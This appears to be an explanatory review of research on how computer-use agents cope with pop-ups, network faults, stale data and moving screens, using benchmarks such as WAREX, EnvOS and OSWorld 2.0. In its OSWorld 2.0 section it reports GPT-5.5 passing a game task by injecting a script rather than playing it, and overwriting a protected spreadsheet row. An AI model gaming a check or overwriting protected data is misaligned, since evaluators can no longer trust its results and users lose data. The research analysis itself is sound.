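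Agents coped much better when they could close the dialog. In a further test of D-GARA's interruptions, Chen and colleagues removed the option to dismiss the dialog. An update prompt, for instance, offered "Install Now" but no "Close," so the agent had to go through the update and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's robust success rate fell from 96% to 41%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's from 82% to 9%. A test with only closable pop-ups would have made both agents look robust.

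Newer models still perform worse when disrupted. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and a group of people on 236 Android tasks with ten kinds of anomaly. Some of these tamper with the agent's own clicks or reasoning, but three are ordinary interruptions: unexpected windows and alerts, a screen that stops responding, and a sudden jump to the home screen or another app. The scores are pass@3.

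| | Clean score | Unexpected window | Frozen screen | Thrown out of the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 26.3% |

People lost at most 1.3 points when interrupted, so the interruptions barely make the tasks harder for anyone who knows how to use a phone. The three large commercial models lost between 9 and 15 points. GUI-Owl-7B, a small open model that scored only two points below GPT-5.4 without interruptions, lost up to 37.

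### Web pages that fail to load

Network failures produced the largest losses. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested them with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the websites it visits. The proxy can delay a page for ten seconds and show a connection error, or return the "500" error of a failed server. In either case a person would normally refresh the page, and Kara and colleagues expected an agent to do the same.

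They added these faults to three existing benchmarks and tested GPT-4o on each with a different agent program. The tests used 660 tasks from WebArena, which has copies of typical sites such as a shop and a forum; 112 from REAL, which imitates well-known sites; and 643 from WebVoyager, which uses live sites. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

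| Benchmark | Fault | No fault | With fault | Retention | Fault plus refresh instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Network | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.30 | 7.1% |
| WebArena | Server | 12.4% | 5.3% | 0.43 | 9.0% |
| REAL | Network | 17.0% | 4.5% | 0.26 | 3.6% |
| REAL | Server | 17.0% | 7.1% | 0.42 | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | Network | 42.0% | 2.0% | 0.05 | 41.0% |
| WebVoyager | Server | 42.0% | 30.0% | 0.71 | 41.0% |

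WAREX's headline drop of "over 70%" on WebArena is easy to misquote because it is relative. In absolute terms, the score fell by 8.7 percentage points. The paper's text says the refresh instruction improved WebVoyager's score under server errors by 0.25%, but its appendix, the source of the figures above, shows a rise from 30% to 41%.

The instruction raised WebVoyager's score with network errors from 2% to 41%, almost its score without disruptions. The agent could already recover from these errors, but it usually didn't try again without the instruction. Agents have little reason to learn to retry on a static benchmark, where pages nearly always load.

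The same instruction did not help the agent on REAL when the network failed. The average run grew from 6 steps to 19, so the agent did persist, but it solved four tasks instead of five. Both agents used GPT-4o, so the difference must come from the agent programs or the sites. WebVoyager's agent program, for example, goes to Google when it reaches an error page, which probably explains why server errors hurt it less than the others.

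Kara and colleagues also found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button, which is consistent with D-GARA's results. But when a deceptive pop-up offered free bitcoin, GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of REAL's 112 tasks. Because this pop-up tests resistance to fraud, the result is weak evidence of how agents handle ordinary interruptions.

Agents that bypass the screen and call software tools directly have similar trouble. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) made such tools fail, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the two models they tested, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion. Most of the faults they introduced were permanent, however, so retrying the broken tool would not have helped.

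### How an interruption turns into a failure

In records of individual runs, UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked a pop-up even though the button it needed was in full view. Sun and colleagues call these clicks unnecessary, though many people would close the pop-up too. Each click uses up one of the few steps in the run (the paper gives the limit as 10 in one place and 15 in another). Because the pop-up exists only in the screenshot, clicking it doesn't close it and may set off something in the program beneath, giving the agent a second problem to solve.

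A worse version of this problem occurs on phones, where some agents mistake the interruption for part of the task. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that went through a dialog screen by screen and used most of their steps before returning to the user's task.

Other failures occur when an agent is wrong about what caused a change. On a static benchmark, an agent can safely assume that its last action caused any change on the screen, but that assumption is unsafe in a dynamic environment. In one AgentHijack run, UI-TARS-1.5-7B was partway through creating a file when the test software simulated an accidental click that opened a menu. The agent stayed in the menu and tried to save the file, which did not exist yet. In another run, the software minimized every window. The agent concluded that its previous action had closed the program it was using, though clicking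 the program's icon would have restored the window.

These mistakes didn't lower UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score much. It fell by 1.7 points with the stray click and by 3.4 with the minimized windows, so the model must often have recovered, or have been working on a task it would have failed anyway.

When the environment is broken, some agents persist too long and others give up too soon. UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept clicking and typing on a machine with no internet connection until it ran out of steps. Under network errors, the WebArena agent in WAREX reported tasks as impossible when a refresh might have fixed the page, which cut its average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The first error page looks much the same whether the fault is brief or lasting, so a sensible agent would try a few times and then tell the user. Repeating the action is often enough for small faults. Liu and colleagues found that dropped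 or delayed taps did the least damage to most of their agents, which tapped again when nothing happened.

Finally, an agent can handle an interruption correctly and still resume in the wrong place. In one D-GARA run, GPT-4o had typed a search term into an app when the app crashed. It recognized the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. The search box no longer held the term, but GPT-4o's record of past actions showed that it had already typed it, so it pressed the search button and failed the task. Liu and colleagues also saw agents close a pop-up correctly and then return to the wrong part of the task or stop early.

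### Why are the losses on OSWorld-Noisy so small?

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much more reassuring results from OSWorld-Noisy, a version of OSWorld that simulates a second person using the same computer. This simulated person might write a note in a text editor or browse some folders while the agent works. Notifications and update dialogs also appear, and occasionally something moves or partly covers the agent's window. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell only from 22.7% to 20.3%, keeping 89% of its original score. A version trained on clean runs fell from 30.3% to 28.3%, keeping 93%.

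These losses amount to seven and six tasks out of 300. If they are typical, a static score is a good guide to how an agent will do on a shared desktop, and the larger losses elsewhere come from unusually harsh tests. There is some evidence for this, as UI-TARS-1.5-7B's retention of 0.89 here is almost the same as its 0.90 on the six milder disturbances in AgentHijack.

But the disturbances in OSWorld-Noisy are mild. Each task gets only one, fixed in advance so that every model faces the same one. It never types into the agent's window or touches a file that the grader checks, and the agent can recover from it in a few actions. Many of the disturbances need no response. Zhou and colleagues also removed 55 tasks that depend on restricted websites, so the test provides little evidence about how agents handle network problems.

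A single perturbation can still lower an agent's score substantially. AndroidReality also pairs each task with just one perturbation, and the eight open agents tested on it lost between 13 and 36 points. Some of its perturbations, such as a larger font, last for the whole run, which may account for part of the difference.

The choice of model matters too. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved fewer than a quarter of the clean tasks, even with eight attempts per task. The tasks a model this small can solve are probably the short, simple ones, which are least exposed to interruptions.

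The scoring may further understate the harm from interruptions, because both scores are pass@8, which counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. Suppose an interruption lowers an agent's chance of success in a single attempt from 0.50 to 0.35, a serious loss with a retention of 0.70. If the attempts are independent, pass@8 falls only from 0.996 to 0.968. The table shows the effect of the same 30% loss at three levels of ability.

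| Single attempt, clean | Single attempt, disturbed | pass@8, clean | pass@8, disturbed | Retention in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.97 |
| 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.728 | 0.588 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.149 | 0.107 | 0.72 |

Pass@8 hides almost all of the loss in single-attempt success on tasks that the agent can do half the time, but very little of it on tasks that it almost never manages, so how much it hides on OSWorld-Noisy depends on the mix of tasks. On the 86 tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B was known to solve occasionally, its pass@8 fell from 73.3% to 66.3%, a retention of 0.90. If all 86 were equally hard for it, its single-attempt success rate would have fallen from about 15% to 13%, a retention of about 0.84. This estimate is rough, because the tasks certainly differ in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues could show the actual loss by publishing single-attempt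 scores from the runs they already have.

### Does practice with interruptions help?

Zhou and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with and without disturbances, using two methods. In ENVS, which they developed, the software tries several actions from the same point in a task, keeps the runs that succeed, and trains the model to imitate them. In ARPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from which of its own attempts succeed. The final test used different disturbances from those in training.

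| Training | Clean pass@8 | Disturbed pass@8 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% | 0.89 |
| ENVS, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% | 0.93 |
| ENVS, disturbed | 29.0% | 29.0% | 1.00 |
| ARPO, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% | 0.89 |
| ARPO, disturbed | 22.3% | 21.7% | 0.97 |

Practice with disturbances raised retention under both methods, but it made the agent little better, if at all. With ENVS, the agent solved two more of the 300 tasks under disturbance and four fewer without it. With ARPO, both scores fell, and retention rose only because the clean score fell further. Training helped more than adding disturbances to it did, but most of the benefit was on the 86 tasks that the model had practiced, all of which were also in the test. On the other 214, the version of ENVS trained with disturbances solved 5.1% under disturbance, up from 1.9% for the untrained model.

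One likely reason for the weak effect is that the untrained model lost only 2.4 points to disturbances, so there was little to recover.

AgentHijack proposes an agent that shows larger gains, though mostly in two places. The agent starts from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and is trained further on screens with random visual disturbances. A second copy of the model, the "onlooker," inspects the machine before the run starts and describes what changed after each step.

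| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AgentHijack's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Locked screen | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Other seven disturbances (average) | 20.3% | 22.8% |

Overall retention rose from 0.75 to 0.80. On the seven disturbances other than pop-ups and the locked screen, it fell from 0.84 to 0.82, because the agent improved more on clean tasks than on these. The gain on the locked screen is partly due to the onlooker's instructions, which describe two problems to look for, a login screen and a lost connection. When the onlooker finds one, it reports the fault and requests a repair. Asking for help is a good response to a locked computer, but knowing in advance which two faults to expect makes the job easier. For pop-ups, the agent had practiced with visual disturbances on 128 tasks from the benchmark itself.

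Training agents on examples of recovery looks more promising. In the journal version of their paper, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on runs in which an agent recovered from a web failure. The model's error recovery rate rose by 88.9%. This figure is again relative, so it is consistent with a rise from 18% to 34% or from 45% to 85%.

Gan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because interruptions initially lowered their models' scores more. GUI-Owl-7B scored 63.1% on clean tasks and 43.2% with unexpected windows. Ordinary training raised the clean score by 6.8 points but the interrupted score by only 2.1, so the ratio of interrupted to clean score fell from 0.68 to 0.65. Training with unexpected windows raised the interrupted score by 11 points, to 54.2%, with about the same improvement on clean tasks. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they tested each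 model on the same kind of disruption it had trained on, which makes success more likely.

Training helped much less with disturbances that last several steps. When GUI-Owl-7B was trained on tasks in which the phone repeatedly forced it out of the app, its score on that disturbance rose only from 26.3% to 29.2%. Gan and colleagues think the model relies too heavily on the current screen. That screen is enough for spotting and closing a pop-up, but an agent sent back to the home screen also has to work out from its history what it was doing and how far it had got.

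## What happens when the facts of a task change while the agent is working?

Unlike a pop-up, which gets in the agent's way without changing the facts of its task, some changes leave the screen looking normal but invalidate something the agent read earlier. For example, a manager might lower a spending limit just after the agent has noted the old one. The agent's information is then stale, meaning it was correct when the agent read it but no longer is. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because a program checks a value at one moment and relies on it later.

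Stale information is hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks broken. The agent can finish without a failed click, report success and still have done the wrong thing. Information can't go stale during a task on a static benchmark, so an agent that rereads a record only wastes steps.

### A clinic session that moves

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built two office tasks around a single unannounced change. In the first, the agent uses a mailbox, a calendar and a clinic's booking portal to find and confirm a suitable appointment. A run goes like this:

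1. The agent opens the portal's list of sessions and reads where the session takes place.
2. It opens the booking form. That request triggers the change, and the software moves the session to a different clinic in its database.
3. The agent chooses a clinic, reviews the booking and confirms it.

The agent can check the list of sessions at any time, and the list would now show the new location. To succeed, the agent has to book the location that is in the database when it confirms. Before testing any model, Kadu and colleagues used scripted runs to check that the change happened at the right moment and left the task solvable.

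They then gave Claude Opus 5 the same 16 bookings under three conditions, which differed only in what the confirmation page showed.

| Confirmation page | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

Opus 5 failed all 16 runs with nothing extra and 14 of the 16 runs with the reminder, each time because it used the old location. It followed the link in only one of the runs with the reminder. With the current location on the page, it failed once, because it never completed a booking.

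Opus 5 was therefore capable of making these bookings, but it didn't find out that the session had moved unless the page showed the new location. Kadu and colleagues offer several possible reasons why displaying the location worked so much better than a reminder, including that the new value visibly contradicts the old one and that the agent doesn't have to go back to the record. Their experiment can't separate these effects. Running out of steps is not a good explanation for the failures with the reminder, though, since those runs ended in a booking.

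The agent's memory may also play a part. At every step, the test software makes a new call to the model and gives it the current page, a list of recent actions and its own short notes. A location copied into a note looks the same whether it is current or out of date.

Some earlier, exploratory runs of the clinic task had similar results. When a notice announced the change, Opus 5 succeeded on 7 of 8 tasks. When the change was silent, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 failed all four tasks it attempted. Four runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they provide no evidence that a stronger model solves the problem.

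### An insurance limit that changes

In the second task, the agent works as a claims adjuster and has to approve the right amount for an insurance claim:

approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current policy limit)

The limit changes after the agent has read it and opened the approval form. The agent can't change an approval after submitting it. In one claim, the customer asks for 4,206.18 and the deductible is 350, which leaves 3,856.18. The limit is 6,725 when the agent first looks, so the full amount seems payable. Then the limit drops to 1,700, which becomes the correct amount to approve. With no extra display, Claude Sonnet 5 approved 3,856.18, more than twice the new limit. Opus 5 approved 1,700.

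Sometimes the agent has to redo the calculation, not just copy the latest limit into the form. In another claim, 2,694.51 is left after the deductible and the limit rises from 1,550 to 3,050. The correct amount is now 2,694.51, because that is below the new limit.

Kadu and colleagues ran ten claims with each model, once with no extra display and once with the current policy shown again before approval.

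| Model | No extra display | Current policy shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without the display, Opus 5 reread the policy page after the change in all ten of its runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in one of its ten. The agent approved the correct amount in those 11 runs and in none of the other nine, as one would expect, because the policy page was the obvious place to learn the new limit.

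The display helped Sonnet 5 and Gemini more than the table shows. Sonnet 5 approved the correct amount in all ten runs with the display, but failed one because it put extra words before the required result line in its final report. Gemini approved an outdated amount in nine of its ten runs without the display and in none of the runs with it. It still failed five runs with the display because it used up its 40 actions before approving anything. Gemini received its screenshots by a different route from the Claude models, so the table does not cleanly compare different companies' models.

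### Which differences survive correction for multiple tests?

Because each task appears under every condition, Kadu and colleagues could compare results task by task. The comparison excludes tasks with the same result under both conditions. If the display made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to favor either condition.

In the clinic experiment, 13 tasks succeeded with the current location and failed with the reminder alone, and none did the reverse. If both outcomes were equally likely, the probability of a split that lopsided, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)^13, or about 0.0002. For Sonnet 5's insurance claims, the split was 8 to 0, and the same calculation gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)^8, or about 0.008.

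Kadu and colleagues also applied the Holm correction across a set of 12 tests, because running many tests will produce some low p-values by chance. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on, and a result still counts as significant if its adjusted p-value stays below 0.05.

| Comparison | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened | Uncorrected p | Corrected p |
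|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Opus 5: location shown, against reminder | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| Clinic, Opus 5: reminder, against nothing extra | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insurance, Sonnet 5: policy shown, against nothing extra | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Insurance, Opus 5: policy shown, against nothing extra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first of these differences remained significant after the correction. The Sonnet 5 result was significant before the correction, in the test that Kadu and colleagues had registered in advance. Gemini's improvement (5 to 0, p = 0.06) was not significant even without the correction, and it was not in the set of 12.

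The Sonnet 5 result narrowly misses statistical significance. If the grader had accepted the correctly approved claim with the badly formatted report, the split would have been 9 to 0 and the corrected probability about 0.04. Kadu and colleagues also chose the 12 tests after they had seen the insurance results, and five of the 12 are placeholders for comparisons that they never ran or didn't finish. The evidence that the display helped Sonnet 5 is weaker than the evidence from the clinic, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the display didn't help.

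### One model, two results

With no extra display, Opus 5 failed every clinic task and passed every insurance task. An evaluator who had run only one of these experiments would have concluded either that it never handles stale information correctly or that it always does.

The wording of the instructions may explain much of the contrast. The insurance instruction asks for the limit "as it stands when you approve," which hints that the limit could change, while the clinic instruction has no similar hint. The two tasks also differ in their software and in what the agent has to work out, so measuring the effect of the wording would require repeating the clinic task with a hint added. Sonnet 5 and Gemini mostly failed to act on the insurance hint.

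The results also show that the interface can make a large difference. Adding one line to the confirmation page took Opus 5 from 2 successes to 15 on the same change. On the insurance claims, showing Sonnet 5 the policy again helped about as much as replacing it with Opus 5 would have. A company that controls its own software may therefore find it easier to fix the confirmation page than to wait for a model that rechecks everything, but it can't do this if its agent works on other companies' websites.

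The experiments don't measure how much the change itself affected performance. The session moved under all three clinic conditions, and the limit changed under both insurance conditions. There is no matching set of runs in which everything stayed the same, so there is no clean score from which to calculate retention. Opus 5 succeeded in all three clinic control runs, in which an unrelated session moved, and each model passed its single insurance control run, in which nothing changed. Opus 5's clean score on the clinic tasks was probably high, which would put its retention near zero, but this is a guess based on a handful of runs.

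The timing is also the worst case, because the software always made the change between the agent's reading and its decision, whereas real changes mostly fall at other times. In the insurance runs with the two Claude models, the change typically came about 20 seconds after the agent last saw the old value, and the approval came about 76 seconds after that. If a record changes at random, on average once in an eight-hour working day, the chance of a change in a gap of a minute and a half is about 0.3%. That chance rises to about 18% if the agent reads the record at the start of a 1.6-hour job.

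### Messages that arrive during a long task

*OSWorld 2.0* has tasks of about that length. Its 108 tasks would take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for those in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, against about 30 on the older benchmark. The tasks come from fields such as finance, research, engineering and video production, and many require information from several programs.

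XLANG Lab also built 31 websites for the benchmark, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Because the lab controls these sites, every run can start from the same accounts and messages, and the test software can send the agent new emails or chat messages partway through a task. A simulated user can answer if the agent asks for missing information.

One task shows how much an agent has to keep track of. The user wants to be reimbursed for the costs of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The agent has to read the expense policy for account codes, find receipts in the mailbox, check them against bank charges, and look up the user's employee number in an old expense report. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee, taxes, and a total of $2,353.99. While the agent is working, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim, so it has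 to revisit earlier decisions.

In one run of this task, an agent took 493 steps and earned 76% of the available credit. It lost points over the location for a daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments, but neither mistake is evidence that it had trouble with the new email.

The changes matter more in a task about purchase orders. An accountant asks the agent to fill in an order form using rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. As the agent reads the requests, notifications appear in the corner of the screen. One makes an exception for a camera, and a later one raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. An agent that read the rules only once would fill in the form incorrectly, even if it followed those rules perfectly.

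Unlike the changes in EnvOS, someone announces these, so the agent doesn't have to suspect that a record has changed. It still has to read the message, work out which earlier decisions no longer hold, and correct them. The paper's analysis of agents' behavior suggests that they are weak at correcting earlier decisions, since recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of any model's activity.

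### Why is 20.6% weak evidence about change?

When XLANG Lab released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, 20.6%. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Most of this 63-point gap must have causes other than the difference between a static test and a changing one.

*OSWorld 2.0* labels only 10 of its 108 tasks "dynamic environment," meaning that new information arrives during the run. Even if Opus 4.8 failed all ten because of the new information, removing it would raise the score by at most 10/108, or 9.3 points. Including the six tasks in which the screen keeps moving, such as one with a drifting pop-up, would bring the total to below 15 points. At least 48 of the 63 points therefore have nothing to do with changes during the run.

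Both models did badly on long tasks even when the facts did not change. Opus 4.7 fully completed 3 of the 10 tasks labeled dynamic and 12 of the other 98. GPT-5.5 completed 11 of those 98.

Task length is one likely cause. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that would take more than 163 minutes. Even 24% is far below the roughly 80% that leading models score on the original OSWorld, so the specialized software and scattered information probably matter too.

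The scoring is also much stricter. Epoch AI explains that full completion requires the agent to pass every checkpoint in a task, of which there are about 27. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, would complete only about 25% of tasks (0.95^27). Real checkpoints are not independent, since one early mistake can cause several failures, but the calculation shows how small errors add up. Opus 4.8's partial score, the average share of credit it earned per task, was 54.8%.

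### How did agents do on the ten dynamic tasks?

Comparing the dynamic tasks with the whole benchmark removes some of these problems, because their length and scoring are more alike. The table shows results for the five models with scores broken down by task type.

| Model | Partial score, dynamic tasks | Partial score, all tasks | Full completion, dynamic tasks | Full completion, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
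| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.1% | 49.1% | 30% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 49.5% | 30% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 41.5% | 10% | 8.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 16.3% | 21.5% | 0% | 2.8% |

The two strongest models earned three or four points less partial credit on the dynamic tasks than overall, but their rate of full completion was more than twice as high. Neither difference is strong evidence, because there were only ten dynamic tasks. A gap of four points in the average is less than half the credit for a single task, and three completions out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. Sonnet 4.6's partial score was lower by almost half on the dynamic tasks, which is more suggestive, but those tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to the messages.

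The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so dividing 45.1 by 49.1 does not show how much of its performance an agent keeps when the rules change mid-task. XLANG Lab could measure that by rerunning the ten tasks with the final rules in place from the start.

These numbers don't fully support the paper's claim that dynamic environments, tracking many items, and inferring unstated information are among the lowest-scoring challenges. Opus 4.7 scored 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, which is above its overall average, and it did worse on tasks that involve following a tutorial (43.2%) than on the dynamic ones.

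A low score on a dynamic task also doesn't show that the change caused the failure. An agent might have gone wrong long before the new message mattered. For this reason, the researchers behind *OSWorld 2.0* audited the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each one of three labels for each challenge in the task:

- Handled: the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
- Blocked: the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
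- Untested: the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason, or found a way around it.

The purchase-order task shows why the labels are useful. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the later corrections, but missed a delayed approval for a Salesforce request. The auditors labeled this run blocked. Opus 4.7 missed the same approval but kept the order form intact. GPT-5.5 made a different kind of mistake, which can also happen when nothing in the environment changes. It edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

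Successes can also be misleading. In a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 passed by adding a script to the page that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. The auditors labeled the run untested because GPT-5.5 never had to keep up with the game by looking at screenshots.

EnvOS avoids much of this uncertainty by making the change depend on the agent's actions. The limit changes only after the agent has read it. When Kadu and colleagues applied similar labels to Sonnet 5's ten insurance runs without the extra display, they found that the agent had encountered the change in all ten. It handled the change once and failed nine times. These ten runs are better evidence about stale information than the ten dynamic tasks in OSWorld 2.0, even though EnvOS's tasks are far simpler.

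### Newer scores

Partial scores have risen quickly since June. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on September 3, gives these results for runs of up to 500 steps:

| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (best at launch) | 54.8% |

Yutori collected many of the newer figures from other companies' announcements, and it sells a computer-use agent that it ranks on the same list. The step limit matters for any comparison, since Opus 4.7 scored 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% with 500.

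These numbers aren't comparable to the 20.6% from June, which counts only fully completed tasks. Partial scores also don't determine completion rates. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the latter limited to one action at a time, had nearly equal partial scores of 49.5% and 49.3%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%. Fable 5.1 has very probably completed more tasks than either, but its partial score of 77.9% is consistent with quite different completion rates.

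Yutori's list also doesn't separate the ten dynamic tasks from the rest, so Fable 5.1's entire 23-point lead over Opus 4.8 could come from tasks in which no new information arrives. In the exploratory clinic runs, where a record changed without notice, Fable 5.1 failed all four of its tasks.

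## What happens when something changes while the agent is still thinking?

In the clinic and insurance tasks, information became outdated over several steps. It can also become outdated within a single step, while the agent is thinking between taking a screenshot and clicking. This delay is shorter, but no agent that works from screenshots can avoid it.

Time spent thinking doesn't lower an agent's score on a static benchmark, so the score gives almost no information about whether the agent is fast enough for a screen that changes while it is thinking.

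### How long is the delay?

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, on 37 of the benchmark's tasks. Using GPT-4.1 as its main model, the agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user under 30 seconds. Another task, creating a user account with access to only one folder, took all 50 allowed steps and more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds per step.

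Model calls for planning the next step and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of this time, while taking screenshots and carrying out actions took at most 4% each. Late steps can take three times as long as early ones because each prompt includes the history of all earlier steps. The agent is therefore most exposed to changes late in a task, when it has the most work to lose.

Some of the 48 seconds may not fall between looking at the screen and clicking, since the agent also spends time reflecting on its previous action. But planning takes about half of the time, so the gap in that run was probably at least 25 seconds. Adding the accessibility tree makes the gap longer. Abhyankar and colleagues found that generating the tree takes between 3 and 26 seconds. The tree seemed to protect GPT-4o from a change of theme, but it also means an agent acts on an older view of the screen.

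Agent S2 is slow because it makes several model calls per step. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds. The delay thus varies by a factor of about ten between agents, and two agents with the same OSWorld score could differ by that much.

### How likely is a change during the delay?

Suppose that changes arrive at random, at an average rate r, and that the agent's delay is d. Divide the delay into n very short pieces. The chance of a change in any one piece is about rd/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rd/n)^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−rd). The chance of at least one change is therefore

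1 − e^(−rd)

The table gives this chance for a fast agent and for one as slow as Agent S2.

| Average time between changes | 4-second delay | 48-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 minute | 6.4% | 55% |
| 5 seconds | 55% | over 99.9% |

These are the chances for one step. Over 50 steps, with a change every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one change during a delay is 28% for the fast agent and 98% for the slow agent.

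Most changes on a real screen are harmless, so r should count only those that affect the agent's next action. The formula also assumes that changes are independent of the agent's actions, which is often false. For example, a web page may keep loading for a few seconds after the agent clicks a link. The test software for *OSWorld 2.0* pauses for three seconds after every action, which gives the page time to load but also lengthens each cycle.

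### A close button that won't stay still

One task in OSWorld 2.0 shows how delay can make a correct plan fail. The user asks the agent to select the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, on a travel website. A pop-up offering $88 off drifts over the search results. The agent locates the Close button in its screenshot and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved.

In three consecutive screenshots from one run, the pop-up was at the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right. The agent's clicks kept missing. It noted that "the popup keeps reappearing," but its clicks had never closed it.

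When a target moves continuously, additional reasoning can't shorten the delay, but it can sometimes help an agent get around it. The agent might predict where this pop-up is heading, for example, or open the hotel's page by another route. The paper's claim that no amount of additional reasoning can compensate for the delay is too strong, because its own audit of the runs records that Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and continued to the checkout.

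Scores on the six OSWorld 2.0 tasks with moving screens are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-5.5 earned 57.8% of the available credit, Opus 4.7 earned 36.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 4.7%. But GPT-5.5's successes include the dinosaur game, which it passed with a script, so its lead doesn't show that it reacts faster to what it sees.

### Events that come and go between screenshots

The drifting pop-up is at least visible in every screenshot. Other events begin and end between two screenshots, so the agent never sees them at all. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built a benchmark around such events, called DynamicGUIBench. It has 149 tasks, runs on OSWorld's software and covers four kinds of situation:

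- A warning, security prompt or error interrupts the work.
- The task depends on something that happened a moment ago, such as the last item selected.
- A list changes, so the agent has to choose the newest or cheapest entry, not the one in a fixed position.
- Something in a text, image or video, such as a subtitle, determines what to do next.

In one task, a web page briefly shows a cache error message telling the user to click Refresh. The message is gone by the next screenshot, and a typical agent then clicks the Login button repeatedly.

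The latest screenshot isn't enough to choose the right action, because the page looks the same whether or not the message appeared. The agent should click Refresh if it did and Login if it didn't. An agent that goes only by the screenshot will do the same thing in both cases, so if they are equally common, its first click can be right at most half the time, however well it reasons. Keeping older screenshots doesn't help, because none of them shows the message. The agent could still recover by trying the other button, provided the first click did no harm.

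Small and older models did badly on these tasks. The table compares their scores with their OSWorld scores. Both allowed up to 50 steps.

| Model | OSWorld | DynamicGUIBench |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 19.8% | 10.7% |
| o3 | 17.2% | 8.7% |

The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the drop can't be attributed to the hidden events alone. Running the same 149 tasks with each message left on the screen would show how much of the drop the hidden events cause.

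### Watching the screen between actions

An obvious remedy is to show the agent what happened between its observations. Liu and colleagues recorded the screen continuously, grouped similar frames together and gave the agent the most informative ones. They also added a second model to comment on the agent's progress and a step to correct the agent's record of past actions. With these additions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 15.1% to 22.1%, a gain of about ten tasks.

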